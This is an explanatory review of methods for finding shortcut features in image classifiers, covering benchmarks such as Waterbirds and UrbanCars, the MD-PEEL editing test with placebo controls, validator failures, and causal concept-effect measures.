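Waterbirds is a set of images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines as the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

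Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained an ordinary network on these pictures. The network correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land and 95.9% of waterbirds on water, but only 86.0% of landbirds on water and 74.1% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in training, was 98.0%, which hides the lower accuracy on mismatched pictures. Because the outline of each bird is known, software can replace the background without changing the bird. Replacing it with a random land or water scene changed the network's answer in 13.1% of test pictures.

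UrbanCars has two planted shortcuts. Each picture shows an urban or country type of car, a background, and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures. Alavi's network was 98.5% accurate on the training mixture. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points when only the background conflicted with the car, by 10.1 when only the object did, and by 61.4 when both did.

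Alavi also made Waterbirds-2S, a version of Waterbirds with a translucent watermark as a second shortcut. The background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures, and the watermark does in 90%.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

A method can look better than it is when the researcher already knows which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the case where the user doesn't know the shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

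To confirm that a classifier used the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the classifier had not assigned to the signal's class, and counted how many it then assigned to that class. They called a classifier "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every planted signal.

They then compared the two kinds of classifier using four saliency methods. For hand X-rays with a tag, they measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, two unrelated pictures score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Heatmaps from the classifier that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, but those from the one that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Clark's team later got similar results with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

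The team also compared the two classifiers' heatmaps for X-rays without a tag, since a user might have only such X-rays if the tag is rare. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the user. The similarity scores only partly support this. For three of the methods they were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But a user with only one classifier has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

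TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them specifically, and it gave no false positives. It was less reliable at detecting the blur. When the team compared only the other concepts, the two classifiers looked alike.

In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, it was 3 with a saliency map, TCAV, or a list of influential training images, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different method to compare classifiers with and without shortcuts,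 and concluded more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

### Hypotheses from the classifier's mistakes

Alavi let software look for shortcuts without a list of candidates. The method, called MD-PEEL, starts from the classifier's mistakes and ends with an editing test:

1. For each class, collect a "trouble" group of up to 200 held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or only just right, and a "confident" group of the 500 training images that it gets right by the widest margin.
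2. Have a vision-language model describe the images, use CLIP to find words that fit one group better than the other, and have a language model turn the differences into at most eight hypotheses per class.
3. Drop hypotheses about the object itself, such as the shape of the bird.
4. Edit 100 images from each group. The confident images lose the context that accompanies success, and the trouble images gain it.
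5. Have a validator, another vision-language model, reject edits that altered the object or did not work.
6. Compare the change in the logit with the change from placebo edits.
7. Check 50 accepted edits of each kind with a second judge, and drop the kind if too many altered the object.

The classifier then trains on edited images in which the confirmed signals no longer match the label, and the search begins again. Retraining helps find more signals because a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one. In an experiment with small pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi planted four shortcuts. One network barely responded to the faintest, a pattern of fine stripes, which changed its logit by an average of 0.08. After retraining had removed the other three shortcuts, the average change in the replacement network was 2.97.

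The classifier's mistakes are a good place to start if the shortcut causes many of them. On Waterbirds, 93% of the landbirds in the trouble group were on water, compared with none in the confident group. On UrbanCars, about three quarters of the trouble group had a conflicting background, but half of the validation pictures conflict by design, which gives the method far more examples than an ordinary collection would.

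### Why counting class changes can miss a shortcut

Suppose the object in a picture contributes 2 to the logit and two shortcuts contribute 1.5 each. The classifier predicts the correct class if the total is positive. Changing a shortcut to its opposite changes its contribution from 1.5 to −1.5.

| Picture | Object | Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | Score | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | Correct |
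| Shortcut 1 changed | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Correct |
| Shortcut 2 changed | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | Correct |
| Both changed | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Wrong |

Neither edit changes the predicted class on its own, so a test that counts class changes would miss both shortcuts, even though together they outweigh the object. Measuring the change in the logit reveals both, because each edit lowers the logit by 3.

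Testing more pictures helps only a little. An edit to shortcut 1 changes the class only in pictures where shortcut 2 already conflicts with the object. If shortcut 2 conflicts with the object in 5% of pictures, the edit changes the class in 5%, which someone could easily mistake for noise. GIFT and the counterfactual frequency tables of Hinns and Martens both count class changes, so they share this weakness.

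Alavi observed the problem in networks trained on images of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the networks' answers. A test based on class changes found all eight shortcuts in one of the five runs, only one shortcut in another, and none in the other three. The logit test found all eight in every run.

The logit test can also fail if the shortcuts' contributions aren't additive. Suppose each shortcut has the value 1 or −1, and the score is 2 plus 3 times the larger of the two. The original score is again 5, and changing both shortcuts again gives −1, but changing only one leaves the score at 5, so only a joint edit would reveal them. This was not a serious problem in Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, where the effects of single edits predicted the network's accuracy for combinations almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

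For the experiments with four and eight shortcuts, Alavi used PEEL, a simpler method that starts from a given list of edits. PEEL averages the size of each change in the logit and ignores its direction, so positive and negative effects can't cancel out. MD-PEEL takes direction into account, confirming a hypothesis only if the logit falls when confident images lose the context or rises when trouble images gain it. With either method, an edit can move the logit for reasons unrelated to the signal, so the placebo is essential.

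### A placebo must perform the same operation

Alavi's first placebo edits, a slight change in brightness or a faint blur, were too weak for this test. The method selected the confident images for their extremely high scores, and almost any large edit makes an extreme score less extreme. For example, replacing one forest with another can lower the score of a confident landbird image, even though the bird is still on land.

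A better placebo performs the same operation but keeps the signal's value. It replaces a background with another scene of the same type, moves a watermark instead of removing it, and replaces the second object in UrbanCars with another of the same kind. The table gives the average fall in the logit for confident images and the average rise for trouble images, over three runs.

| Dataset | Confident, placebo | Confident, real edit | Trouble, placebo | Trouble, real edit |
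| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds-2S | 0.7 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 1.9 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| UrbanCars | 1.6 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

The real edits clearly have a larger effect than the placebos, but the placebo effects are large enough to be mistaken for real signals. When Alavi treated the placebos as candidate signals and compared them only with changes in brightness and blur, 10 of 30 passed. Under this weak comparison, 9 of 28 signals also passed in classifiers that had already been retrained to ignore them. When the comparison was with a placebo made by the same operation, none of those 28 passed, and all 34 edits confirmed in the first round still did.

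Alavi adopted this placebo after seeing the main results, so these figures are an unplanned check on the finished experiment. Some edits also have no such placebo. A clean picture has no watermark to move, so adding one can't be compared with moving one, and the evidence for the watermark comes from removing it. The random patches that DeGrave's team swapped between X-rays had a related flaw, since few contained letters.

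### Results with exact edits

With exact edits, MD-PEEL confirmed the background in all three runs on Waterbirds and both shortcuts in all three runs on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds-2S, it confirmed both shortcuts in all five runs, although in one run the watermark appeared only in the second round, after retraining had removed the background shortcut. It confirmed the same signals when the trouble group was chosen without labels, using low confidence and disagreement between two networks.

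These results are a limited test of discovery, because the language model had to match each hypothesis to one of the benchmark's own operations or to none. In one run, the hypotheses for landbirds included waterfront scenes, seaside settings, forests, vegetation and bamboo. The model matched all five to the same background swap, so they shared one result. That result shows that the network uses the type of background, but it doesn't show whether bamboo matters. Hypotheses about sailboats and branches had no matching operation, so they went untested.

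The test rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses that had a matching operation, so the evidence that it can reject a wrong hypothesis comes from the placebos and the retrained classifiers.

### Results with generated edits

Most real datasets have no exact edits, so the method needs a generator and a validator. Before the main test, Alavi tried several editors on 200 images per dataset, with instructions that named the planted shortcuts. InstructPix2Pix edits the whole picture following a text instruction, while inpainting repaints only the area outside the object. The last two columns cover only edits that the validator accepted.

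| Dataset | Editor | Altered the object | Made the intended change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds-2S | InstructPix2Pix | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Waterbirds-2S | Inpainting | 0% | 45.8% |
| Waterbirds | InstructPix2Pix | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Waterbirds | Inpainting | 0% | 53.4% |
| UrbanCars | InstructPix2Pix | 81.4% | 41.9% |
| UrbanCars | Inpainting | 0% | 78.5% |

An accepted edit that alters the object can make an unused signal look important. Suppose a classifier ignores the background, but one in ten accepted background edits also changes the bird and moves the logit by 10. The logit then moves by 1 on average, entirely because of the changes to the bird. A placebo edit from the same editor would correct for this only if it changed the bird equally often.

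Checking a sample of accepted edits limits this error but doesn't rule it out. If all 50 checked edits are clean, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 5.8%, since at that rate the chance of drawing 50 clean edits is 5% (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). To test the check, Alavi included an edit that pasted in a bird of the other class. The logit test correctly flagged it as influential, and the check removed it because all 50 examples had changed the bird.

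The validator is most vulnerable when a search can exploit its mistakes. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits that changed the classifier's answer, with CLIP as the validator. On the cat and dog pictures, the accepted edits covered 70% to 99% of the image with almost the same pattern each time. The animal was gone, but CLIP still gave the original class a probability of 0.53 to 0.60, just above the threshold of 0.5. Of all the tested edits that altered the object, CLIP accepted 79% for cats and dogs and 92% for Waterbirds-2S. When Alavi replaced CLIP with a perfect validator, the search found no significant edit on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, so better validation alone would not have made the search work there.

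Protecting the object solved most of this problem in MD-PEEL's main test, where only 1 of 6,922 accepted edits on the three datasets altered the object. However, many edits did too little. Depending on the dataset and the type of edit, only 14% to 43% changed the background from land to water, from urban to country, or the reverse, though some edits, such as those that added a sailboat, were not meant to. The placebos, which should have left the type of background alone, changed it in up to 23% of cases. For trouble images in Waterbirds-2S, they changed it more often than the real edits did (16.7% against 13.9%).

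MD-PEEL still confirmed background hypotheses on all three datasets. A real effect is harder to detect when the edits are weak or the placebos also alter the signal, so a positive result is more informative here than a negative one.

A validator can also reject valid edits. If it mainly rejects those that change the classifier's answer, a signal the classifier uses will look harmless. In a simulation, Alavi tested a statistical upper limit on a classifier's error under such edits. The limit failed in 98% of repetitions when the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the answer. It never failed when the validator rejected half of those edits.

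### The watermark that nobody proposed

In the first run with generated edits on Waterbirds-2S, none of the 16 hypotheses mentioned a watermark or text. Yet the network did use the watermark, since changing it in exact edits moved the logit by an average of 2.6, compared with 4.4 for the background. The editing test never examined the watermark because the earlier steps had not proposed it.

One likely reason is that the watermark alone caused few mistakes. Among waterbirds in the trouble group, 15% had a conflicting watermark, not much more than the 10% in the training data. With exact edits, the same run found the watermark after retraining had removed the background shortcut. With generated edits, Alavi repeated only the proposal step on the retrained network, and that step again produced 16 hypotheses about backgrounds and none about the watermark.

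Proposing the watermark as a signal would not have been enough, because none of the image editors could reliably add or remove one; the best success rate was 9%. Finding only the background in an automated search is therefore not evidence that a classifier ignores watermarks.

### What data alone cannot identify

Editing images can show that a classifier uses the background, but calling the background a shortcut requires a further judgement. Suppose we have pictures of birds in which both the bird and the background usually match the label. The training data could be the same whether the bird or the background determines the label.

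The two worlds differ when conditions change so that the bird and the background always disagree. The same picture is then labeled "waterbird" in one world and "landbird" in the other. A classifier that labels 90% of these pictures correctly in the first world labels 10% correctly in the second. Alavi proves that the two accuracies add up to 100% for any classifier, so no analysis of the original data can show which feature will stay reliable. We know that the bird defines the label from knowing what a waterbird is, not from a pattern in the pictures.

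It is easier to tell whether a classifier uses a feature, because we can run the classifier on pictures that never occurred in the data. In the earlier example with signals a and b, we can flip only b and see whether the output changes. This test is only as reliable as the edit, and it covers only the signals that someone has thought of and can change.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues defined their causal concept effect formally, which makes its assumptions easier to see. They describe an image I as the product of concepts C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, each present (1) or absent (0), and of random variation ε:

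I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε)

Here g is the process that makes the image. The causal concept effect of C₀ on a classifier f is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

where E is an average over images and "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves the others as they are.

In the two-shortcut example, switching shortcut 1 from matching the label to conflicting with it lowers the logit by 3, whether shortcut 2 matches or conflicts. The probability falls by 0.11 if shortcut 2 matches (from 0.99 to 0.88) and by 0.61 if it conflicts (from 0.88 to 0.27). The size of an effect on the probability scale therefore depends on what else is in the picture.

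The definition assumes that we can change one concept and nothing else. This fails if two concepts exclude each other. For example, a scene that is entirely forest stops being so if we add a beach. The effect also depends on the process g. A classifier may respond differently if we paste the same cut-out car into every street than if we photograph streets with and without cars.

### Effects that pass through other concepts

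Some concepts change others in the world. If a person in a photograph were older, they would be more likely to have grey hair. An edit that ages the face but keeps the hair brown answers one question, and an edit that lets the hair change with age answers another. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, address the second question by combining three parts:

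- the classifier
- a generator that turns a list of concepts and an original photograph into an edited photograph
- a causal model that states which concepts influence which others, and how

They measure the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the classifier would have given a different answer for this image if someone had changed a concept. One example is a woman whom an age classifier labels "young". The team set the concept "young" to 0 and generated four versions of her:

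| Edited photograph | Classifier's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Older | Young |
| Older, with grey hair | Old |
| Older, with glasses | Old |
| Older, with grey hair and glasses | Old |

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that she would have grey hair, glasses or both if she were older. We can't get that number from the classifier and the photographs, so it has to come from the causal model.

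Bjøru and colleagues calculated it in three ways for the same classifier. A fully specified causal model gave 0.121. A model that allowed every mechanism consistent with the data gave a range of 0.121 to 0.138. A model in which age does not influence hair or glasses gave 0, because only the first photograph counts in that case.

The last figure comes closest to testing whether the classifier uses apparent age alone. The others also include the effects of grey hair and glasses on the classifier's answers, which matter to someone who wants to predict those answers as people age. The difference is small here, but would be larger if the causal model made grey hair nearly certain in old age.

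The framework also relies on the generator to draw each concept without changing the rest of the photograph, and on the chosen concepts to cover enough of what the classifier uses. The causal model is harder to check because, as Bjøru and colleagues point out, no amount of data, even from experiments, fully reveals the mechanisms it describes, so designing it takes knowledge of the subject. In their examples, the causal links between concepts came from a language model.
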